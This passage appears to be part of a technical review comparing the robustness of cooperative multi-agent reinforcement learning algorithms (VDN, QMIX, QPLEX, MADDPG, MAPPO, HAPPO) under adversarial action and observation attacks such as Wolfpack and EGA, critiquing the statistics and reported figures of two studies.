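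The attack is timed using a prediction model, which estimates how much team value a four-step attack would destroy if it began now or at any of the next 19 steps. The attack is more likely to begin now if the predicted loss is largest for an attack starting now.

Wolfpack picks each forced action to minimise the team value, whereas EGA minimises the victim's own value. This makes almost no difference for VDN and QMIX, because the team value never rises when one agent's value falls, but it can make a difference for QPLEX. Suppose a QPLEX agent's advantage is −1 for retreating and −2 for stopping, while its teammates all take their best actions. If the weights are 7 for retreating and 1 for stopping, retreating lowers the team value by 7 and stopping lowers it by 2. Wolfpack would therefore make the agent retreat, while EGA would make it stop.

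### Maps and attack budgets

Lee and colleagues used six SMAC maps: 3m, 8m, 2s3z, MMM, 3s_vs_3z and 1c3s5z. On 3s_vs_3z, three Stalkers face three Zealots, and on 1c3s5z each side has one Colossus, three Stalkers and five Zealots. Every team first trained normally for a million time steps, and the teams with a defence then trained for three million more.

The budget limits the number of attacked steps, and it is the same for all three attacks on a given map. EGA changes one agent's action per attacked step, while Wolfpack changes the actions of a whole group in each of its three follow-up steps. The last two columns below follow from the group sizes.

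| Map | Attacked steps per game | Agents in the follow-up group | Most actions EGA can change | Most actions Wolfpack can change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3m | 4 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 8m | 4 | 3 | 4 | 10 |
| 3s_vs_3z | 8 | 1 | 8 | 8 |
| 2s3z | 8 | 2 | 8 | 14 |
| 1c3s5z | 8 | 4 | 8 | 26 |
| MMM | 8 | 4 | 8 | 26 |

The reported attack budgets for two maps conflict. The results list one Wolfpack attack per game on 3m (four attacked steps) and two on 3s_vs_3z (eight steps), but the list of settings gives eight steps for 3m and four for 3s_vs_3z. The list of settings probably has the two numbers swapped, because Yuan and colleagues also used four on 3m and eight on 3s_vs_3z. The error wouldn't affect the ranking of the algorithms, since all three have the same budgets in the results, but it would matter to anyone repeating the experiment or comparing maps.

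The table also helps to explain why Wolfpack looks so much stronger than EGA. On MMM, QMIX won 10.4 per cent of games under Wolfpack and 70.6 per cent under EGA, but Wolfpack could change more than three times as many actions. The two attacks can change the same number of actions only on 3m and 3s_vs_3z. On 3m, Wolfpack did much more damage to QMIX, which won 31.0 per cent of games, compared with 66.5 per cent under EGA. On 3s_vs_3z, Wolfpack did less damage than EGA, with QMIX winning 84.4 per cent of games compared with 72.4 per cent under EGA.

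### QPLEX loses most on average

These are the mean win rates over the six maps for teams trained without a defence.

| Attack | VDN | QMIX | QPLEX |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.6% | 98.7% | 98.4% |
| Random actions | 77.8% | 78.6% | 62.3% |
| EGA | 73.8% | 69.6% | 57.2% |
| Wolfpack | 44.1% | 39.4% | 33.1% |

Under every attack, VDN's win rate falls least and QPLEX's falls most. Under Wolfpack, the win rate falls by 51.5 percentage points for VDN, 59.3 for QMIX and 65.3 for QPLEX. The algorithms that can represent more team value functions lose more, which suggests that a more expressive decomposition makes a team more fragile. One possible but untested explanation is that a more expressive algorithm learns closer teamwork, which suffers more when one member acts unexpectedly.

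The order is much less consistent on individual maps. The table shows win rates under Wolfpack, with the standard deviations Lee and colleagues report.

| Map | VDN | QMIX | QPLEX |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3m | 20.5 ± 5.5 | 31.0 ± 11.8 | 11.8 ± 7.5 |
| 8m | 24.5 ± 12.5 | 11.4 ± 13.3 | 30.7 ± 11.1 |
| 2s3z | 54.0 ± 4.0 | 39.8 ± 7.5 | 30.8 ± 4.3 |
| 3s_vs_3z | 91.5 ± 0.5 | 84.4 ± 4.8 | 63.7 ± 24.3 |
| 1c3s5z | 55.5 ± 2.5 | 59.2 ± 4.3 | 41.9 ± 6.1 |
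| MMM | 18.5 ± 9.5 | 10.4 ± 14.3 | 20.0 ± 12.5 |

VDN has the highest win rate under attack, followed by QMIX and then QPLEX, on only two of the six maps, 2s3z and 3s_vs_3z. QPLEX does best on 8m and MMM. If we compare drops in win rate instead, 1c3s5z also fits the pattern, because VDN won only 83.5 per cent of games there before the attack. The results vary so much between maps that six are too few to settle the order. Paired t-tests on the win rates across the six maps give p-values of about 0.10 for VDN against QPLEX and 0.29 for VDN against QMIX.

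VDN's results also seem to come from fewer training runs than Lee and colleagues state. They say all their results are averages over five runs, with win rates taken over 100 games. An average over five such runs must be a multiple of 0.2, so it cannot be 20.5. Two runs with 15 and 26 wins would give both the average of 20.5 and the standard deviation of 5.5. All 18 results for undefended VDN teams under attack can be matched by two runs in this way. On 8m, the two teams would have won 12 and 37 games, a larger difference than the one between the best and worst algorithms on that map.

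### Random actions give the clearest comparison

A low win rate under EGA or Wolfpack may reflect a better attacker rather than a weaker team, as with Chen and colleagues' traitors. Lee and colleagues trained the attackers separately from the teams they attack, but each attacker evaluates actions with the same type of value function as its victim. QMIX, for example, can estimate the values of poor actions inaccurately, so the action with the lowest estimate may not be the most harmful.

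VDN may have had an easier test for a more specific reason. Its team value is a sum, and Wolfpack's first strike changes only one agent's action. If agent $i$ is that victim, everything else cancels:

$$\Delta Q_{tot} = Q_i(a_i) - Q_i(\tilde a_i)$$

The teammates' values have dropped out, so the formula can't be used to predict which of them would help. QMIX and QPLEX avoid this problem because the effect of one agent's value on the team value can depend on what the others do. If the code follows the published formula, Wolfpack's follow-up victims in VDN teams were more or less arbitrary, which could make the attack weaker. When Lee and colleagues attacked QMIX on 8m and MMM, striking the agents closest to the first victim did less damage than striking the predicted helpers.

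Another problem with EGA is that its strength varies greatly between studies. When Yuan and colleagues tested undefended QMIX on the same six maps, it won about 32 per cent of games under EGA. Lee and colleagues report 69.6 per cent, although they used the same published attack code. The budgets differed slightly on 8m and 1c3s5z, but the averages on the other four maps are still 29 and 66 per cent. Under random actions, QMIX won about 75 per cent in the earlier study and 78.6 per cent in the later one, so it is likely that the teams were about equally fragile and the earlier study had better attackers. The difference between the two studies' EGA results is more than twice the gap between VDN and QPLEX.

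On 8m, random actions did more damage than EGA to all three algorithms. QPLEX, for example, won 40.0 per cent of games under random actions and 58.5 per cent under EGA. EGA chooses which agent to attack, when to attack it and its lowest-rated action, so it should do more damage than random actions, unless the random attack struck several agents at once.

The random attack doesn't depend on any value function, and it gives the most consistent result. QPLEX had the lowest win rate on all six maps. If the three algorithms were equally fragile, the probability of the same one coming last every time would be 1 in 243. VDN and QMIX were almost level on average, so these results suggest that QPLEX is unusually fragile but don't support a ranking of all three.

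Even this comparison has weak points. QPLEX came last by only about 1 percentage point on MMM and 1.5 on 1c3s5z. Lee and colleagues also ran QPLEX from a different code library than VDN and QMIX, so some of the difference could come from the software. Small differences in the number of attacks also have a large effect. When Yuan and colleagues varied the EGA budget on 2s3z, undefended QMIX won 59.2 per cent of games with six changed actions, 42.1 per cent with seven and 26.7 per cent with eight. Each extra action lowered the win rate by more than the 11 points that separate VDN from QPLEX under Wolfpack.

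### Adversarial training changes the ranking

Lee and colleagues also propose a defence, WALL (Wolfpack-Adversarial Learning for MARL), in which Wolfpack attacks the team throughout training. The learning algorithm stays the same, but the team practises with teammates that are temporarily out of control. In the MMM battle described above, a team trained with WALL faced the same attack on the same units. The unattacked units moved in front of the first victim and concentrated their fire on the enemies targeting it, and the team won.

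They compared WALL with five other kinds of training:

- RANDOM exposes the team to random actions.
- RARL trains the team against one attacker that keeps adapting to it.
- RAP draws the attacker from a group.
- ERNIE uses no action attacks and instead discourages an agent from changing its behaviour when its observation changes slightly.
- ROMANCE, Yuan and colleagues' own defence, trains the team against the EGA archive.

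The table gives mean win rates under Wolfpack. Lee and colleagues report averages of 56.3 per cent for QPLEX with RAP and 50.8 per cent for QPLEX with ROMANCE, but their results for the six maps average 61.4 and 57.3 per cent, so the table uses those figures.

| Training | VDN | QMIX | QPLEX | Gap between best and worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 44.1% | 39.4% | 33.1% | 11.0 |
| RANDOM | 61.5% | 63.5% | 53.2% | 10.3 |
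| RARL | 49.4% | 52.5% | 51.3% | 3.1 |
| RAP | 65.0% | 58.5% | 61.4% | 6.5 |
| ERNIE | 43.2% | 50.5% | 53.3% | 10.1 |
| ROMANCE | 57.9% | 59.1% | 57.3% | 1.8 |
| WALL | 91.0% | 93.4% | 92.6% | 2.4 |

With WALL, the three algorithms are nearly level, and VDN drops from first to last. The gap between them also shrinks under attacks that WALL teams did not train against, from 16.3 to 1.3 points under random actions and from 16.6 to 0.9 under EGA. The choice of training matters far more than the choice of algorithm, since WALL raises each algorithm's win rate under Wolfpack by 47 to 60 points.

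Part of the shrinkage is unavoidable, because win rates above 90 per cent leave little room for the algorithms to differ. With WALL, VDN teams still lose 9.0 per cent of their games under Wolfpack, about a third more than the 6.6 per cent that QMIX teams lose. On 8m, the hardest map for WALL, VDN wins 71.5 per cent of games, compared with 83.6 per cent for QMIX and 84.5 per cent for QPLEX.

ROMANCE is better evidence that the gap closes, since teams trained with it win fewer than 60 per cent of their games and still finish within 2 points of each other. ERNIE leaves a 10-point gap but reverses the original order, with QPLEX first and VDN last. QPLEX is clearly last only without a defence and with RANDOM, whereas we would expect it to trail under most kinds of training if expressiveness itself made a team fragile.

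Yuan and colleagues had already tried ROMANCE with all three algorithms on a single map, 2s3z. It made each of them much more robust, which agrees with the later results, but they present their results only as graphs.

### Why there is no MAPPO column

EGA and Wolfpack need a value for every action an agent could take, which neither MAPPO's policy network nor its usual critic provides. To attack MAPPO in the same way, an attacker would have to train a separate value function for the finished team, and the result would depend on how well that function was trained.

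The random attack has no such requirement, so Lee and colleagues could have run it unchanged on MAPPO or HAPPO. That would have shown how QPLEX's weakness compares with the robustness of the other family. Later work has not filled this gap by reusing their defence, WALL. *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes WALL as a baseline, but again trains it with QMIX.

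## The 82,620-experiment study: MADDPG, MAPPO and HAPPO under thirteen disturbances

Lee and colleagues compared three value-decomposition algorithms, whereas Li and colleagues compared only policy-gradient methods: MADDPG, MAPPO and HAPPO. They trained each algorithm on 18 control tasks, tested the trained teams under 13 disturbances, and repeated this with many different training settings. The experiments took about 230,000 hours of computing on a GTX 4090 graphics card, or about 26 years on a single card.

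The study can't compare the two families, but it can test whether random action selection protects a team against false observations. If random selection does protect the team, MADDPG should do worse than MAPPO and HAPPO, because its policies are deterministic.

### Robustness during a disturbance, resilience after it

Li and colleagues define robustness as the average return a team earns while the disturbance is acting on it:

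$$J^{\text{robust}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{u}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{\pi,u}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r_t \,\Big|\, s_0\Big]\Big]$$

Here $\pi$ is the team's policy, $u$ is a disturbance drawn from a fixed set, and $s_0$ is a normal starting state. To measure resilience, they start a new episode in the state $s_u$ where the disturbance left the team, and then let the team play undisturbed:

$$J^{\text{resilience}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{u}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=t_u}^{\infty}\gamma^t r_t \,\Big|\, s_u\Big]\Big]$$

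A power grid is robust if it keeps its voltage steady despite faulty sensors, and resilient if it restores the supply after an earthquake. Earlier work on multi-agent learning often used "robust" and "resilient" interchangeably.

Two cases with a pair of quadrotors (small drones with four rotors) show that a team can be resilient without being robust, or the reverse. In the first, each drone had to fly to its own goal while an attacker falsified its observations. The drones reached roughly the right area but could not hold their positions. When they started from the disturbed state with accurate observations, they flew to their goals easily, so the team was resilient but not robust. In the second case, the disturbance added more and larger obstacles. The drones still reached their shared goal, with minor collisions. But when they started from the disturbed state, which was close to the goal,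 one drone accelerated too hard, overshot and had to turn back, so this team was robust but not resilient. The paper's appendix has these two labels reversed.

Both measures are plain returns rather than drops in return. If a disturbance reduces one team's return from 100 to 70 and another's from 80 to 65, the first team counts as more robust although it lost twice as much.

Resilience is even harder to compare between algorithms, because each team starts its recovery from the state its disturbance left it in. A fragile team may start from a worse position, so its low score could reflect the earlier damage rather than a poor recovery.

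### Eighteen tasks, but no value decomposition

| Environment | Tasks | Agents | Steps per episode | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot hands | 6 | Two hands with 24 degrees of freedom each | about 80 | Continuous |
| Quadrotors | 6 | One per drone | about 1,600 | Continuous |
| Traffic | 3 | 25 traffic signals, or 7 or 8 vehicles | about 1,000 | Discrete |
| Voltage control | 3 | 6, 22 or 38 solar-power inverters | about 200 | Continuous |

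The hands push blocks, stack them and throw objects to each other. The drones fly in formation, avoid obstacles and swap places at high speed. In the traffic tasks, agents time the signals on a grid of streets or adjust the speed of cars in a line. The voltage agents keep a power network within safe limits when rooftop solar panels produce too much or too little.

Every experiment ran in simulation, although Li and colleagues call these environments real-world. The hands and drones are models of actual robots, and the voltage tasks use public data from power grids. The label fits traffic less well. Li and colleagues excluded the one traffic task modelled on an actual city, Monaco, because its signals have different observations and actions, and the remaining signal task uses an artificial five-by-five grid.

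The study left out value decomposition methods because it required continuous control, but the traffic tasks have discrete actions, so VDN, QMIX and QPLEX could have been tested on three of the 18 tasks. Li and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest that others use the study's published code to test these methods. Testing a trained QMIX team would require three functions to load the network, reset the agents and return their actions. The code also supports SMAC, so researchers could compare value decomposition and policy-gradient methods under the same disturbances without new software.

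### The thirteen disturbances and their budgets

The study uses three kinds of observation attack and three kinds of action attack. It tests each kind on all agents and, separately, on a single agent, which makes twelve disturbances. The thirteenth is a change in the environment.

| Target | Random | Greedy | Learned | Budget for all agents | Budget for one agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observations | Gaussian noise | The false observation that changes the agent's behaviour most at that moment | False observations from an attacker trained by reinforcement learning | $\epsilon = 0.1$ | $\epsilon = 0.2$ |
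| Actions | Random actions | The action that looks worst at that moment | Actions from a policy trained to lower the team's reward | $\epsilon = 0.1$ | $\epsilon = 0.2$ |

For observations, $\epsilon$ limits the size of the change. For actions, it is the probability that the disturbed agent takes the attacker's action instead of its own, so the agent follows the policy $\epsilon\hat\pi + (1-\epsilon)\pi$.

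Doubling the budget for the attack on one agent does not always make it as strong as the attack on all agents. With two robot hands, both attacks replace 0.2 actions per step on average. With the voltage task's 38 agents, the attack on one agent still replaces 0.2 actions per step, while the attack on all agents replaces 3.8, or 19 times as many.

The budget for the learned action attack on a single agent is also unclear. The main text gives a probability of 0.2 for every action attack on a single agent, but the appendix gives 1 for the learned version. With a probability of 1, the attacker controls the agent completely, like the traitor that Guo and colleagues used.

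For the environment change, Li and colleagues run 50 games with randomly altered properties and keep the worst result. Some of these properties are physical, such as the size of the obstacles or the top speed of the cars, while others affect the scoring. In the robot-hand tasks, for example, the reward for rotating an object varies between 0.7 and 1.3 times its usual size, so a team can score lower without behaving any worse.

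### How the count reaches 82,620

Each combination of a trained team and a test counts as one experiment:

$$5 \text{ seeds} \times 27 \text{ settings} \times 18 \text{ tasks} \times 34 \text{ models} = 82{,}620$$

A seed fixes the random numbers in a training run, so five seeds mean five independently trained teams. The 27 settings are one test without a disturbance, 13 tests of robustness and 13 of resilience. Since every team goes through all 27, the formula implies 3,060 trained teams.

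The 34 models come from varying 15 hyperparameters, which are settings chosen before training, such as the learning rate or network size. Li and colleagues first train with default values and then change one hyperparameter at a time. But the published list contains 28 alternatives to the defaults, which makes 29 versions, not 34. Counting each algorithm separately gives 24 versions of MADDPG, 23 of MAPPO and 22 of HAPPO, or 69 in total. The formula also has no factor for the three algorithms. The figure of 82,620 experiments is therefore best read as an indication of scale.

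### No overall winner, but different weaknesses

Li and colleagues found no significant difference between the three algorithms in overall robustness or resilience. However, MADDPG coped better with disturbed actions, while MAPPO and HAPPO did better with disturbed observations.

The overall result depends on the mix of disturbances tested. Six of the 13 affect observations and six affect actions, so one algorithm's advantage under observation disturbances can cancel another's under action disturbances. MADDPG might have come out ahead if the set had included more action attacks.

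Readers also can't tell how large the differences are, because the paper and its appendices contain no table of scores for each algorithm and no effect size or test statistic for either of the two advantages. The published description would fit a gap of 2 per cent or 50 per cent. Nor does the lack of a significant overall difference show that the algorithms are equal, because rewards vary widely between tasks and this variation could hide a moderate gap.

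The default hyperparameters may also have favoured MAPPO and HAPPO. Li and colleagues drew on the published code for both algorithms when choosing them, then ran a pilot study to find values that worked on most tasks. They used the same general defaults for MADDPG, an older algorithm that *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* describes as no longer widely used.

### Exploration noise and disturbed actions

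Li and colleagues attribute MADDPG's advantage to the noise it adds to its actions throughout training, which keeps the agents practising with slightly wrong actions. MAPPO and HAPPO also begin with very random behaviour, but their policies become more deterministic as they improve. By the end of training, a disturbed action may lead to situations the team has not seen for a long time.

Whether noise teaches a team to be careful depends on how the critic learns. *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments* (2017), which introduced MADDPG, trains each agent's critic towards the target

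$$y_i = r_i + \gamma\, Q_i'\big(x', \mu_1'(o_1'), \dots, \mu_n'(o_n')\big)$$

Here $x'$ is the next situation, $o_j'$ is what agent $j$ observes in it, $\mu_j'$ is a slowly updated copy of agent $j$'s policy, and $Q_i'$ is a similar copy of the critic. The target includes no noise in the next actions, so it is computed as if every agent will act exactly as intended from the next step on. This critic would rate a drone's route very close to a pillar as safe as long as precise flying avoids the pillar.

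By default, the large study's version of MADDPG uses a different target, which adds up the rewards from 20 recorded steps and then adds the critic's estimate. This difference helps support the explanation. The agents took those 20 steps with noise, so a collision caused by the noise would lower the value of the risky route. This gives the team a reason to keep its distance from the pillar, in addition to its experience of drifting off course.

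The explanation still needs a direct test, which the study's data could provide. Li and colleagues trained MADDPG with five levels of noise. If the noise makes MADDPG robust to disturbed actions, that robustness should fall when the noise is very low. But they report only how noise affected robustness to all disturbances together, and more noise helped on some tasks and hurt on others. Too much noise can push even a good team into states where it learns little of use.

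The action attacks also differ slightly between algorithms. Against MADDPG, which learns action values, the greedy attack picks the action with the lowest value. MAPPO and HAPPO have no such values, so the attack picks the policy's least likely action. If a MAPPO agent sets a motor between −1 and 1 and normally chooses a value near 0.6, its least likely action is −1, which may be a violent change. The attack on MADDPG relies on the critic's value estimates, which may be wrong for actions the team rarely takes. Part of MADDPG's advantage could therefore come from weaker attacks. The random attack avoids this problem, but the paper does not report its results by algorithm.

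### A centralised critic cannot explain the observation result alone

For observations, Li and colleagues credit the centralised critic of MAPPO and HAPPO, which they say makes learning more efficient and the policy more robust to noise. But MADDPG also has a centralised critic, and later algorithms took the idea from it. The explanation must therefore be either a difference between the critics or some other difference between MADDPG and the other two algorithms.

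Random action selection is the obvious candidate explanation for why MADDPG did worse under false observations, as predicted. It would also explain why Guo and colleagues' MAPPO teams withstood false observations better than their QMIX teams. However, it conflicts with the explanation for disturbed actions, because if MAPPO and HAPPO become nearly deterministic by the end of training, randomness can offer them little protection against false observations. Both explanations can hold only if a small amount of remaining randomness helps with observations but not with actions.

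Continuous control further weakens the argument from randomness. A tiny change in a QMIX agent's action values can switch its choice from "fire" to "retreat". A MADDPG agent controlling a motor has no such threshold, so a small observation error may change the motor's force only slightly.

How much the force changes depends on how steep the policy is. Bukharin, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Adversarial Regularization*, give a bound for stochastic policies. Let $L_\pi$ be the most that the policy's action probabilities can change per unit of change in the observation. If no observation is wrong by more than $\epsilon$ and rewards lie between −1 and 1, false observations can change the expected return by at most

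$$\frac{2 L_\pi \epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

The bound is very loose. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, it equals $2{,}000\,L_\pi$, while the return itself cannot exceed 100, so the bound is useful only for an extremely smooth policy. But it does suggest measuring how sharply each algorithm's trained policies respond to small changes in their input, which could settle the question. Li and colleagues did not measure this. MADDPG's policies may be steeper because each one follows the slope of its critic, including any errors in that slope. MAPPO and HAPPO limit the size of each policy update, which could keep their policies smoother.

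A smaller doubt concerns the greedy observation attack, which searches for the false observation that maximises the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far two probability distributions differ. The formula as written doesn't work for MADDPG, because its policy is deterministic and has no spread of probabilities. An attacker can instead use the distance between the two actions, as Bukharin and colleagues do for such policies. For normal distributions with the same fixed spread, the divergence is proportional to the squared distance between the two average actions, so both attacks would at least maximise the change in action.

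### Good teamwork predicts robustness only under mild disturbances

Li and colleagues tested whether the teams that perform best in ordinary conditions are also the most robust. They correlated ordinary performance, which they call cooperation, with robustness and resilience. Under environment changes, the correlation was above 0.88 for robustness and above 0.95 for resilience.

The link between a team's ordinary performance and its robustness and resilience was weaker for disturbances that did more damage. This weakening had a correlation with the severity of the disturbance of 0.85 for robustness and 0.76 for resilience. Tuning a team for ordinary performance therefore prepares it reasonably well for mild faults but poorly for a strong attack.

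Much of this pattern follows from defining robustness as the return under disturbance. If a disturbance has almost no effect, robustness nearly equals ordinary performance, so the two must correlate. An attack that reduces every team to nearly the same low score leaves only chance differences, which will not correlate with ordinary performance. A better test would check whether teams with high ordinary returns lose a smaller share of them under disturbance.

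The pattern did not clearly hold for robustness to disturbed actions. The relation between severity and the strength of the link was only 0.37, which could easily be chance (p = 0.19). Li and colleagues found that MADDPG was the exception because it withstood attacks on single agents unusually well. Without MADDPG, the figure rose to 0.69. Excluding an algorithm after seeing the results is a weak basis for a general rule, so the pattern for disturbed actions describes only MAPPO and HAPPO.

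Evidence from value decomposition also suggests that ordinary performance and robustness need not conflict. *Distributionally Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Robust Value Factorization* (2026) trains VDN and QMIX to handle conditions that differ from those in training. In several cases, the robust versions outperformed the standard ones even in the original environment. The suggested reason is that robust training also reduces errors from partial observation, which cooperative agents face all the time.

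### Robustness to one disturbance says little about another

A team that withstands false observations does not necessarily withstand bad actions. Li and colleagues correlated the results for every pair of disturbances. Two attacks on observations usually gave similar results, as did two attacks on actions. The correlations between observation attacks, action attacks and environment changes were significantly lower.

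They describe the three types as uncorrelated, but their test doesn't show this. It compares the average correlations of different groups of pairs, and one group's average can be lower than another's without being zero.

The test also appears to count each pair of disturbances twice. Thirteen disturbances form 78 pairs, but the reported degrees of freedom imply 156 correlations. Counting each pair once would give p-values of about 0.01 for robustness and 0.001 for resilience, so this result would still be statistically significant.

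Li and colleagues draw a similar conclusion about attacks on one agent and attacks on all agents, but the evidence here is much weaker. Twelve disturbances form 66 pairs, while the degrees of freedom imply 144 correlations. Since 144 is 12 times 12, the test probably counts each pair twice and includes each disturbance's correlation with itself, which is always 1. Halving the number of correlations would by itself raise the p-value to about 0.15 for robustness and 0.07 for resilience. The claim may well be true, given how different the budgets are, but these figures hardly establish it.

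Defences have had mixed results. According to Li and colleagues, M3DDPG, a version of MADDPG that trains against the worst actions of the other agents, prepares a team for small disturbances to every agent, but such teams fail when one agent suffers a large disturbance. Bukharin and colleagues were surprised to find that M3DDPG also gave some protection against noisy observations, which it was not designed to handle.

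Bukharin and colleagues' ERNIE defence provides a test in the other direction. Its basic form targets observations, but Lee and colleagues tested it against forced bad actions. Under Wolfpack, it helped QMIX and QPLEX but not VDN. VDN's average win rate rose by only about 3 percentage points under random actions and under EGA. Protection sometimes carries over from observations to actions, but this may depend on the algorithm.

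### Training settings often matter more than the algorithm

In 9 of the 18 tasks, the choice of hyperparameters affected performance more than the choice between MADDPG, MAPPO and HAPPO. Li and colleagues found this with a two-way analysis of variance, which separates the variation in scores associated with the algorithm from the variation associated with the hyperparameters.

A study with slightly different settings could produce a different ranking, which is a serious problem for anyone who wants to rank algorithms. But the comparison between the effects of settings and algorithms is uneven, because the settings include some extreme values, such as learning rates a hundred times apart, while the three algorithms are all reasonable choices. A wider range of settings will produce a wider range of scores. In the other nine tasks, the analysis did not show that settings mattered more than the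 choice of algorithm.

The reported sizes of these effects need care too. Li and colleagues express each change as a share of what the default team had learned:

$$\frac{R_{\text{new}} - R_{\text{default}}}{R_{\text{default}} - R_{\text{untrained}}}$$

Li and colleagues measure improvement as a percentage of the default team's lead over an untrained team. If the untrained team scores 10, a gain of 2 points is an improvement of 2 per cent when the default team scores 110, but 100 per cent when it scores 12. A strong attack can push the default team's score close to that of an untrained team, which helps to explain why a single setting could change robustness by as much as 1,123 per cent and resilience by 1,058 per cent, compared with 190 per cent for ordinary performance. The researchers limit the most extreme values in their averages, but that doesn't remove the effect.

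### Parameter sharing, GAE and PopArt

Three common techniques reduced ordinary performance, robustness and resilience on average.

Parameter sharing gives all agents the same policy network. Learning is faster because every agent's experience trains that network, but one policy has to cover agents with different jobs. Li and colleagues also suggest that a shared policy is more vulnerable when a disturbance affects the other agents. Sharing helped in the traffic tasks, where the agents are alike, so the researchers recommend it for teams of similar agents and advise against it for mixed teams.

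Generalised advantage estimation (GAE) comes from *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (2015). MAPPO and HAPPO use it to judge how much better an action was than expected. At each step, it computes the critic's surprise, $\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$, where $V$ is the critic's estimate of how good a state is. It then adds up the present and future surprises with shrinking weights:

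$$A_t = \delta_t + \gamma\lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + (\gamma\lambda)^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

With the study's values, $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\lambda = 0.95$, a surprise ten steps later still has a weight of 0.54. This makes the estimates steadier when the critic is accurate. If rewards are hard to predict, as in the robot-hand tasks, the critic's errors enter the estimates for many actions. Li and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis and support it by comparing how rewards vary over an episode.

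PopArt deals with the scale of the rewards, so it is of little use in tasks with stable rewards. *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (2016) introduced it for value-based learning, and *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (2018) extended it to algorithms with a policy and a critic. The critic predicts a normalised value $n$, and the actual estimate is $\sigma n + \mu$, where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ track the average and spread of the targets. When these change, PopArt adjusts the last layer of the network so that the estimates stay the same. For example, if $n$ is 1.5, $\mu$ is 100 and $\sigma$ is 10, the estimate is 115. If $\mu$ then becomes 105 and $\sigma$ becomes 20, PopArt changes $n$ to 0.5 to keep the estimate at 115.

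Because these results contradict common practice, Li and colleagues repeated the test with MAPPO on three standard benchmarks. MPE is a simple world of moving particles, and Multi-Agent MuJoCo divides a simulated robot's joints among several agents. Higher scores are better.

| Benchmark and task | Default | Without sharing | Without GAE | Without PopArt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPE, Speaker-Listener | −11.48 | −11.40 | −11.39 | −11.39 |
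| MPE, Spread | −27.56 | −27.25 | −26.12 | −31.86 |
| SMAC, 3m | 18.62 | 11.58 | 18.80 | 18.75 |
| SMAC, 2s3z | 28.74 | 25.21 | 28.07 | 28.80 |
| MuJoCo, Ant | 12,256 | 17,261 | 8,253 | 8,716 |
| MuJoCo, HalfCheetah | 19,273 | 28,280 | 6,629 | 8,876 |

The best choice of techniques depends on the task. Parameter sharing helps in SMAC but hurts in MuJoCo, while GAE and PopArt help a lot in MuJoCo but make little difference in SMAC. These scores were measured without disturbances, so they cannot confirm that any of the three techniques damages robustness.

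The test for parameter sharing also seems to use too many pairs of results. It uses 162, which matches 18 tasks, three algorithms and three measures, but HAPPO can't share parameters, so there should be at most 108. The tests for GAE and PopArt do use 108, as expected for two algorithms. If the pairs are formed this way, the tests count the ordinary performance, robustness and resilience of the same teams as separate evidence. These measures are closely related, so the p-values below 0.001 throughout this part of the study probably overstate the certainty of the results.

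Setting a higher learning rate for the critic than for the policy, so that the critic keeps up with the policy it evaluates, also helped on average. Leaky ReLU, an activation function that lets a small signal through where the usual ReLU outputs zero, helped on average too, as did more exploration for MAPPO and HAPPO.

Some of this advice doesn't hold when settings change together. Li and colleagues used a regression to estimate which individual gains carried over to the best combination of settings for each task. The gains from the higher critic learning rate and from switching off PopArt carried over. Switching off GAE and using Leaky ReLU had negative weights, although the paper recommends both. This evidence supports switching off PopArt in these tasks more strongly than switching off GAE.

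### The best settings for each task

Li and colleagues found that, without a new algorithm, choosing the best hyperparameters for each task improved ordinary performance by an average of 52.60 per cent, robustness by 34.78 per cent and resilience by 60.34 per cent.

They are also optimistic, because the best set is the one with the highest combined score for ordinary performance, robustness and resilience on that task. Someone preparing a team for real use would not know which attack was coming. If many settings are tried and the results vary by chance, the winner's score will usually be partly due to luck. *Coordination Matters* (2026), a benchmark for cooperative algorithms, more cautiously selects hyperparameters on a few representative tasks and uses them for all tasks of similar size, to avoid fitting them to each one.

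The same problem is worse with early stopping. The default is to keep the version of the team from the end of training. With early stopping, Li and colleagues test the team at regular intervals and save the version with the highest sum of ordinary performance, robustness and resilience. This raised robustness by 13.62 per cent on average, but ordinary performance by only 2.85 per cent and resilience by 2.48 per cent. The saved version cannot have a lower total than the final version in those tests, because the final version is one of the candidates.

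Chance alone would produce a gain. Suppose a team's true ability stays constant and each test score has a random error with a standard deviation of 1 point. On average, the best of ten scores will be about 1.5 points above the true value. A fair estimate would require testing the saved team in new games, preferably under a disturbance that was not used to select it. This problem does not affect the comparison between algorithms if that comparison uses the default versions, which did not use early stopping.

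Li and colleagues did make one check with a different training method. They took the settings that had worked best for the ordinary algorithms and used them to train teams with ERNIE. For each observation $o$, ERNIE looks for the small change $\delta$ that alters the policy's output most:

$$R(o) = \max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} D\big(\pi(o+\delta),\, \pi(o)\big)$$

Here $D$ measures the difference between the two outputs. Training minimises the usual loss plus a multiple of $R$, which makes the policy smoother. Bukharin and colleagues found that this could make training unstable, so they let each policy update take into account how the attacker would respond. They trained each method ten times without disturbances, then tested the teams on two altered versions of a traffic task, one with different car speeds and one with noisy observations. The best runs of all the methods were equally good,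 but ERNIE's weaker runs failed less badly than those of the other methods.

ERNIE teams with the selected settings outperformed ERNIE teams with the defaults by 89.43 per cent in ordinary performance, 65.83 per cent in robustness and 82.96 per cent in resilience. The ERNIE teams trained separately, so luck in the original runs cannot explain the improvement, and the selected settings do suit these tasks better. But the tasks and types of disturbance were the same as before, so the check cannot show that the settings would help on a new task or against an unfamiliar attack.

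## Joint attacks on observations and actions, tested on QMIX and MAPPO

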